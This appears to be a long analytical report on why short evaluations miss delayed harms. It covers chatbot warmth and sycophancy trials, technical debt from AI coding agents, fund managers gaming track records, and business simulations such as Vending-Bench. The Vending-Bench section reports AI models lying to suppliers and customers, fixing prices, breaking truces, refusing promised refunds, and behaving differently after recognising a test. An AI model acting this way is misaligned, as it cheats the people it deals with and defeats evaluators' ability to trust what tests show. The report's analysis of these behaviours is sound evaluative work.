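A trial in Britain gives the best evidence on how people's reactions change over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The researchers made the versions using a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to one version, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

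People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The novelty of the warm versions had worn off, and people had also come to like the cold ones more. Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded too.

Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit from the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had used warm and cold versions did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, so the warm versions can't have done the average person much harm in this respect either.

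People became more attached to the warm versions. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this grew over the month. Most of the growth came in the last week, so part of it may reflect that people were about to lose their chatbot. Across all versions, 23% of participants showed a pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

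A separate trial gave 1,506 people a single conversation with a chatbot and questioned them a month later. One conversation with a warm version had no significant effect on whether they intended to seek companionship from AI, while a month of conversations increased that intention by about 6 points. A company that tested only single conversations would have missed this increase.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers use for training overestimate how much people will like such behavior in the long run. They are right about the size of the preference, but the warm versions were still ahead after four weeks, so a developer who compared engagement over the whole month would have made the same choice as one who stopped after a day.

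### Three weeks of flattering advice

The warm chatbots in the British trial were friendly but didn't necessarily agree with everything. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested agreement itself in five studies with 3,075 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers told one to support users' views and made another impartial by removing any praise or agreement from its replies.

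The longest study assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems, usually ones where they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, but they became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask close friends and family.

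These effects are small, and social satisfaction wasn't among the main outcomes. Flattery made no significant difference to three of the four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself).

The effects also appeared quickly. The shift toward asking the chatbot for advice began early and lasted all three weeks. In another of the five studies, with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them. A one-week trial might therefore have found much of the harm if someone had asked participants about their friends and family.

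Another study came closer to an ordinary product test. Five hundred new participants had brief conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. We don't know whether they would have made the same choice after using it for three weeks.

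### Taking ChatGPT away

Researchers who give people a chatbot in a trial have to wait for any slow effects to develop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided much of this wait by taking AI away from people who already used it. Between May and July 2026, they paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked common assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

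Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have gotten from AI. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group. Neither of these two differences had been significant when the break ended, so a study that ended with the break would have missed them.

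The benefit was larger for people who had used ChatGPT longer, which would fit a harm that builds up over time, though early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The benefit did not vary with the time people spent on AI each day, which is some evidence against interpreting the heavy-use correlation in the MIT trial as cause and effect.

The study's design could also partly explain the results. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have made an effort to see friends. More of the one-day group dropped out before the end of the main study (26%, compared with 14% of the two-week group). Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

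The studies that follow people for a year aren't randomized. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. People who were still heavy users by then did have lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. But the second survey measured use, social lives and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led to the heavy use. The most intensive users at the start were also the least likely to return for the second survey.

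For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. When people increased their use of social chatbots, they later reported more isolation on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

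Several trials found no harm or even a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that in a semester-long randomized trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, loneliness fell faster among people who had the app than among those who didn't. The effect of using a chatbot for months seems to depend a good deal on what its makers designed it to do.

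### What the trials could not detect

All of these trials were far too small to measure rare, severe harm. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a trial of 981 people has about an even chance of including none of them. Even if none of the 2,028 people in the British trial had developed such signs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% by the rule of three, twice OpenAI's estimate.

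The MIT and OpenAI studies also excluded anyone under 18, and the British trial and the flattery studies recruited adults. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to assign teenagers to a chatbot that might harm them, but companies still release chatbots that teenagers use.

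The models in the trials were mostly old. The MIT trial and the flattery studies used versions of GPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-70B was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. Newer models could be better or worse. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming warmer, with recent ones approaching the moderate level of warmth at which people in the trial grew most attached. But when clinicians compared answers for OpenAI in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The study that took away participants' access to ChatGPT covered the version they were using in mid-2026, but it can't separate the effects of that version from those of earlier ones.

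No trial has covered years of use, and ChatGPT has existed only since late 2022. Waiting may not solve the problem, because as more people use AI, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that doesn't.

OpenAI has begun to test for some slower problems without waiting for them to happen to real users. Its *Update on mental health-related work* mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These can show whether a model's safeguards weaken after a hundred messages, but not whether a real person sees less of their friends after a year of such conversations.

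## AI coding tools: early speed and later complexity

Slow harms from AI coding tools are easier to study than those from chatbots, which happen in people's private lives. Programmers keep their code in systems that save every change with its date, so researchers can look back at what happened to a project after its programmers began using AI.

The late harm here is *technical debt*, shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes slower. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches through code. The first version only has to handle one language, Python, so a programmer who writes Python's rules into every part of the program can pass every test. Later versions must also handle JavaScript and C++, and then Go, Rust and Java, and each of these changes means rewriting much of the program. A programmer who had kept each language's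 rules in a separate place could add new ones without that rewriting.

A test that scores one finished task ends when the first version works, so code that will be hard to change later can still get full marks. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding, has this limit. It gives an AI agent a real project and a problem to fix, then runs tests on the result. Each task starts from code that human developers wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own work.

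How soon technical debt causes problems depends more on how many changes people make to the code than on how much time passes. Bad code that nobody needs to change again may never cause any.

### 806 projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI model that can write and change code across many files. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for the files that programmers use to give Cursor instructions. It treated the date of a project's first such file as the date the project adopted Cursor. The study found 806 such projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but were similar in programming language, age and recent activity.

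The researchers then subtracted the change in the matched projects from the change in the adopters, much as Microsoft did to measure novelty effects. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines, but the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not rise significantly.

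Two other changes lasted. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that checks code for likely bugs, security problems and poor structure, rose by 30%. Code complexity, which increases when code has more nested branches and loops, rose by about 42%. Much of the increase in warnings came from projects having more code. In an analysis that adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

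A team that judged Cursor after one month would have badly overestimated its lasting effect on their speed. Adopting it might still have been the right choice, because output returned to its earlier level and didn't fall below it.

### Did the debt cause the slowdown?

Output and complexity affect each other, since a busy month adds complicated code, which may slow down the next month. To separate these effects, He and colleagues used complexity from two and three months earlier to predict current complexity. An unexpected event this month, such as a programmer falling ill, can't have changed those earlier values.

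They found that projects with more complex code added fewer lines the following month. Their estimate implies that output changes in proportion to complexity raised to the power −0.72. A 42% rise in complexity would therefore multiply output by

1.42^(−0.72) ≈ 0.78,

a fall of 22%. That is a real cost, but it is far too small to wipe out a gain of three to five times. By the researchers' own estimates, complexity would have to rise by roughly 300%, or warnings by roughly 500%, to cancel the benefit of Cursor. The paper's summary calls debt a major factor in the slowdown, but its discussion accepts that debt alone probably doesn't explain it.

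Another likely reason is that programmers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when programmers were still editing their instructions to Cursor, although they may edit them more when they are busy. If programmers did give up on Cursor, the first-month burst would be partly a novelty effect.

Adoption wasn't random, either. A team might start using Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would bring a burst of code and a lasting rise in complexity even without AI. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that a team began work on such a feature in the same month it adopted Cursor.

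The estimated rise in complexity also depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues tried three methods, and all showed more lines added. Two showed more warnings and complexity, while the third showed small decreases that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the third method had too little data, because it analyzes each month's adopters separately. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the third method's 95% interval for complexity, about −23% to +20%, doesn't overlap with the main method's, +27% to +57%. He and colleagues advise caution about their findings on code quality.

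### Projects that let agents write the code

Cursor's users mostly supervised the AI as it worked. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied nearly the same method to agents that work more independently and submit finished changes for approval. They separated 401 projects with no sign of having used an AI code editor before from 117 that had already used one.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
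|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects new to AI kept much of their gain. Six months after adoption, they were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected, even though their code had become more complex. Complexity was already up 21% in the month of adoption, so evaluators could have detected the increase in a short trial. Its later effects were still an open question, but they had not cancelled the gain in these projects within six months.

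Projects that had already used an AI editor sped up briefly after adopting agents, then slowed down. By the sixth month they were adding about 61% fewer lines than expected. This is the best example here of a short trial that would have favored the wrong choice, but the evidence is weak. There were only 73 comparison projects for this group, and complexity in the adopting projects had started to rise two months before adoption.

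### How long flaws stay in the code

A flaw in code usually does little harm if someone fixes it the next day. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (March 2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues tracked individual flaws through 6,299 projects. They found 302,579 commits labeled as the work of one of five AI assistants and ran automated checks on the code just before and just after each one. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one flaw. Of the flaws the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

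Another bug was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites. An AI agent used a variable it had never defined, which would crash the program whenever that code ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

Older flaws were about as likely as newer ones to have survived (22.8% of those more than nine months old, and 21.3% of those less than three months old). Perhaps programmers remove most flaws early and leave the rest. But the older flaws also came from earlier tools and partly from different projects.

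Nine in ten of the flaws were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The AI commits removed slightly more of these than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues did not compare the AI commits with human ones, so we can't tell whether flaws last longer in AI-written code than in human-written code.

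### SlopCodeBench: agents that extend their own code

Records from real projects mix the agent's work with other people's, but SlopCodeBench tests agents working alone. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. At the first step, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later step, it gets a new request and must extend its existing program with no memory of the earlier conversation. The instructions specify what the program must do, and the agent chooses the internal design.

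After each step, the researchers run tests that the agent never sees, including all the tests from earlier steps. They also record the cost and measure two kinds of decline in the code. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. *Erosion* measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). Each function gets a weight:

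weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code).

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200. Each small one weighs 4 × √25 = 20, so the ten together also weigh 200, and erosion is 50%.

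Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, and Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1. No model completed all the steps of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. This is a harsh standard, because one early mistake can fail every later step. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the tests for the new request were counted.

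Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. In one program, Opus 4.7 kept adding to the same main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

For comparison, the researchers measured 473 human-run projects on GitHub. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and its erosion grew five times as fast from step to step. The growth rates are only roughly comparable, because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature while a human commit may change a single line. When the models were told to avoid bad habits, their first code was cleaner, but in most cases it then got worse at about the same rate as without the instruction.

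### Is messy code harder to change?

Complexity, warnings and erosion are all surrogate endpoints for what a software team cares about, which is the time, money and errors that the next change will involve.

Erosion is a weak surrogate for later test results and cost. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report that its correlation was −0.02 with the share of tests passed at the next step and 0.17 with the cost of that step. The number of lines of code was more strongly correlated with both, at −0.21 for tests and 0.50 for cost.

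Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly measured how agent-written code affects later work in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed working functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. Agents then attempted the same follow-up tasks on the human and agent versions. In 12 of 16 comparisons, covering four models and four benchmarks, agents solved fewer tasks when building on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points.

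Changes in how the agent's code handled errors or bad input helped predict which tasks would fail only on agent-written code, but standard measures of the first version's complexity did not. For example, the agent's program might continue with a missing value and give no warning, where the human version would stop and report an error. More thorough tests of the first version could catch some of these differences before a second task.

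*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents using newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on three consecutive tasks in the same project. The agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on the human developers' code and once on the code they had produced themselves. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. When success also required passing all the tests from earlier tasks, the rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

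Agents did worse on their own code than on the developers' code almost entirely because of earlier mistakes. In two thirds of cases, the agent's own code was already failing an earlier test when the new task began. In the remaining third, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code. For the second task, the starting code fails an earlier test only if the agent got the first task wrong. An ordinary benchmark would have recorded that mistake immediately, but not its effect on later tasks.

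The two studies seem to disagree about agent-written code that passes its tests, and the size of the changes may explain part of the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' study, the developers' typical change was only 17 lines, and no task followed more than two earlier tasks. Patel and colleagues found smaller average drops for bug fixes than for new features or reorganizing code. Neither study would detect technical debt that takes fifty changes to build up.

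Both studies also left out the people who have to work with the code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) examined Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released an early version of its Copilot assistant in 2021. Total output rose, mostly because less experienced contributors submitted more code. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own, a change that a team looking only at total output would have missed. These projects accept code from volunteers, so a company that controls who contributes might see different results.

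### Newer models and the cost of repairs

Technical debt matters less if a later model can clean it up with little effort. None of these studies measured how much effort that would take. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited, but nobody had asked them to. AI commits did remove code smells from real projects, which suggests that simple repairs are already routine. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan published in September for a large study, describes the long-term effects as largely unexplored. The study will also check whether agents can find the parts of a project that need repair.

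By November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page had a leaderboard that included results from newer models on SlopCodeBench. "Effort" is a setting for how much work the model does before it answers.

| Model and effort | Steps with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
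| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Average human project | | 0.34 | 0.19 | |

The newer models write less repetitive code, and at its highest setting GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human project contains. But neither erosion nor the share of steps passed has clearly improved.

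A short trial could lead users to choose the wrong one of Opus 5.5's two settings. Medium effort costs a quarter as much as the other and passes slightly more steps, but it leaves the code more eroded. If erosion makes later changes harder, medium effort should eventually fall behind. It had not done so within the three to eight steps of these problems, but real projects often go through hundreds of changes.

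## Funds, trading models and simulated shops judged by their closing balance

Anyone who can read a program's code can look for mess before it causes trouble, but investors in a fund often see only its monthly returns. A fund can run a dangerous risk for years without it showing in those returns.

A fund can look good over a short evaluation window by selling insurance against crashes. It sells put options, contracts that pay the buyer if the stock market falls below a set level by a set date. In most months the market stays above that level, and the fund keeps what the buyers paid. In a crash, it may have to pay out more than it earned over several years.

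### A fund that looked excellent for eight years

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), Andrew Lo of MIT calculated how an imaginary fund he called Capital Decimation Partners would have performed from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund regularly sold options that would pay out if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by more than about 7%.

The fund would have earned an average of 3.7% a month, compared with 1.4% for the index, and turned each dollar into more than $25. It would have lost money in only six of the 96 months, while the index lost money in 36. Its Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to how much the returns vary, was 1.94, about twice the index's. The fund would have achieved these results by following a fixed rule that took no skill.

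In its worst month the fund lost 18.3%, about twice the index's worst monthly loss, which hinted at its risk. But it recovered, and the period included no day like October 19, 1987, when the index fell by a fifth.

Investors have lost real money this way. XIV, a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse, gained value when markets stayed calm. It rose several-fold in the seven years after its 2010 launch, then lost more than 90% of its value on February 5, 2018.

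Eight years is a long evaluation window for a fund, but it gave Lo's fund very little exposure to crashes, which were the risk that mattered. That risk is closer to System B's rare loss than to the delayed one, because the fund loses money as soon as a crash happens. Selling crash insurance can be a good business, since buyers may pay more than they can expect to get back, as people do when they insure a house. But an investor can't tell from eight calm years whether the fund charged enough.

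### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, showed that a manager without skill can produce the same returns as a skilled one, possibly for years. Suppose the manager bets all of the investors' money once a year, with a 90% chance of gaining 11.1% and a 10% chance of losing everything. On average, investors get back what they put in, because 0.9 × 1.111 ≈ 1. Selling options is one way to make a bet like this.

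An imitator with a 90% chance of winning each year has a 0.9^5, or 59%, chance of winning five years in a row. Out of 1,000 such imitators, about 590 will have a perfect five-year record, with their investors' money up 69%. The other 410 will have lost everything, and people choosing a fund will probably never hear of them. After ten years, about 349 perfect records will remain. An investor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing a given imitator fail would have to watch for 29 years.

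Meanwhile, the imitator collects fees, which at hedge funds have traditionally been 2% of the money managed each year plus 20% of the profits. On $100 million, those fees come to about $4.2 million after the first winning year, even though the bet earns investors nothing on average before fees are deducted.

Three possible changes to how managers are paid would not fully fix this. If investors hold back all bonuses for five years, 59% of the imitators will still collect them. If investors take bonuses back after a collapse, an imitator who loses the bet ends up no worse off than before taking the job. Requiring managers to put their own savings in the fund doesn't deter those who care only about their average gain, because a fair bet costs them nothing on average.

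A large deposit that the manager forfeits if the fund collapses looks more promising. Let the contract pay $10 million for five winning years, and let D be the deposit. The imitator has a 59% chance of the fee and a 41% chance of losing the deposit, so the contract stops being attractive when

0.41 × D ≥ 0.59 × $10 million,

which means that D must be at least about $14.4 million. The deposit has to sit somewhere safe for those five years. But a skilled manager who really can earn 11.1% a year could invest the same $14.4 million privately and gain 69%, or $10 million. That is exactly what the contract pays, so the skilled manager has no reason to sign it either. Changing the numbers doesn't help. The higher the return a skilled manager can earn, the less likely an imitator is to match it, but the more the skilled manager gives up by locking the deposit away.

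Foster and Young conclude that no fee scheme based only on returns can attract skilled managers while keeping imitators out. They assume that managers care only about average gains. Real managers may also fear disgrace or prison, so some schemes probably work better in practice than in theory.

The remaining remedy is to look at something other than returns. Foster and Young argue that investors should be able to see managers' positions and strategies. An investor who could see the options that Lo's fund had sold could calculate how much the fund would lose if the market fell 20%, without waiting years for such a fall.

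Even a list of positions can be hard to interpret. Lo described a second imaginary fund that never sells an option. It trades an ordinary stock, buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises, in amounts that produce nearly the same gains and losses as selling a put. An investor reading its holdings week by week might mistake it for a bargain hunter. To recognize the danger, the investor would have to know the trading rule or calculate how the fund would perform in a crash.

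### Retesting AI trading strategies over two decades

Researchers often test a trading strategy on old market prices, which lets them cover years of trading in a few hours. Even so, many tests of strategies that use language models have been short. FinMem, a trading agent built on a language model, was first tested on five stocks over about six months.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called FINSABER to see whether such results would last. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, they tested strategies on two decades of prices for more than 100 stocks. The advantages that earlier studies had reported shrank considerably. The language models were too cautious when the market was rising, so they earned less than an investor who bought and held. When the market was falling, they took too much risk and lost heavily.

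A six-month test can easily miss one of these two weaknesses, because the market may move in only one direction during that time. However, FINSABER both extended the period and added many more stocks, so its results don't isolate the effect of time. Anyone who tests a strategy on a few famous companies is likely to pick companies that did well. A researcher who tries many stocks and dates can also find a flattering combination by luck, as with the ten variants of System B.

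A language model tested on old prices may also have read during training about the crash it has to trade through. That knowledge should make it look better than it would in a real market. The reported advantages shrank anyway, which makes the negative result more convincing.

### A year of running a vending machine

Evaluators can judge a model that runs a business, like one that trades stocks, by its closing balance. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI-agent research company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and handles complaints. It also pays a daily fee of $2, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

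Some problems in the simulation can arrive late. Suppliers may cheat, miss delivery dates or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. But the model is told in its instructions that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, but each gets its own score.

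Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in early 2026 with an average closing balance of $8,017. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. According to Andon Labs, quoted by Inc., Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors, exploited a desperate one, and lied to suppliers and customers. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model got a 40% price cut by falsely promising a supplier an exclusive deal.

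Claude Opus 5 later raised the record to $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other models. It recognized that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later proposed splitting up products or setting minimum prices. It could report problems to a simulated management, which always sent the same automated reply and never acted.

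Opus 5's $11,182 balance comes from runs in which it had no competitors, while the broken truces and price-fixing come from the Arena. The evidence that it earned the money by cheating is therefore weaker than it looks.

Refusing refunds didn't save much money, either. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both totals cover the same six games, Opus 5 saved about $108 a game compared with Sol, or roughly 1% of Opus 5's closing balance in the solo test.

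Lying to suppliers can save more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives an example from a newer model, Opus 5.5, which was paying $1.35 for each soda. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. The 26% saving accumulates because the machine sells soda all year.

### Why Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less

Claude Opus 4.8 came out between these two record holders. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception and power-seeking that the testers had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often. It also earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so honesty seems at first to have reduced its earnings.

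Most of the reasons Andon Labs gives have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership", more than Opus 4.6's average closing balance. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it kept charging more than its competitors for a Coke after sales had stopped.

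The model also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. When the testers lowered its reasoning setting, its results improved a lot but still trailed those of Opus 4.7. They suspect that long reasoning filled the model's context window, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost information. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs later wrote, in a post collected by Backlist, that Anthropic's report on the model confirmed its weakness against adversarial agents.

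Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and honesty may explain part of the difference. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, so some of its discounts probably came from lies. Nobody has measured how many, but a tester could do so by running the same model with and without a rule against false statements.

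Bad behavior doesn't guarantee a high score. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and was the only model to start price-fixing in its first five Arena runs. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet when operating alone it earned less than Opus 4.7, and in the Arena it finished behind GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8.

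### Newer models

By late September 2026, the model with the highest balance was also one that had never lied to a supplier.

| Model | Average balance after one year, alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes; proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
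| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and competitors; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Lied to suppliers and customers; fixed prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers and never joined a cartel |

These models differ in ability as well as conduct, so the table can't show how much any of them gained by lying. GPT-6 Astra earned more than all the others here, and did so without lying, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol, which lies, isn't large. Astra also cost $810 per run, compared with $104 for Sol. A company that compared only balances and running costs might well choose Sol.

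Some differences in the ranking are also too small to mean much. Andon Labs averaged only five or six runs for each model. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but the leaderboard lists Opus 5's balance with a margin of plus or minus $2,094.

According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model realized that it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it wondered whether the businesses it dealt with were real. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. Some of its suspicion was justified because the test includes dishonest suppliers. A model that behaves this way because it expects a trick might do better or worse running a real shop.

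### Would a longer simulation help?

A simulated year in Vending-Bench is long enough for a bad order to hurt the business or for a supplier to fail. But the simulation has no lawsuits, fines or lasting loss of trust when a model cheats people. An evaluator could see the damage from System B's delayed loss by waiting 90 days. Extending Vending-Bench to ten years would still deduct nothing from the balance for cheating, and the model would keep collecting discounts it had obtained by lying.

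These missing costs could change the ranking without being very large. On its own, Opus 5 earned $1,563 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If its conduct carried a 10% yearly chance of a $20,000 penalty that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't face, the average cost would be $2,000, enough to put Opus 5 behind. The penalty figures are invented, and a real vending machine owner might never get caught. If Andon Labs added such a penalty, about nine runs in ten would still finish without one, and a set of five or six would often include no penalties.

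The known closing date could also give the model a reason to exploit suppliers near the end, because their trust is worth nothing to it after the last day. This doesn't seem to explain most of the lying, since Opus 5.5 invented prices on day 6 of one run and day 200 of another.

Andon Labs found the lies by reading the models' emails, notes and reasoning, much as an investor might ask to see a fund's positions. Because models also misremember prices, the testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This required no new runs. A buyer who read the email about the $1.00 sodas on day 6 would learn something that even the final balance on day 365 would not show.

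A model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8, by contrast, once refused to fix prices because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules", so its better conduct may partly be an attempt to avoid penalties programmed into the test.

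Real businesses avoid some of this uncertainty, but they build up exposure to risk slowly. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, six language models and more than 500 human users, with total sales of a little over $14,000. In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit with real money. In early December 2026, a business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and was down $177, while Same Day Funeral Programs had made two and was down $503. With so few sales, neither business had had many opportunities to refuse a refund.

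## Reliability testing: weapons, software and self-driving cars

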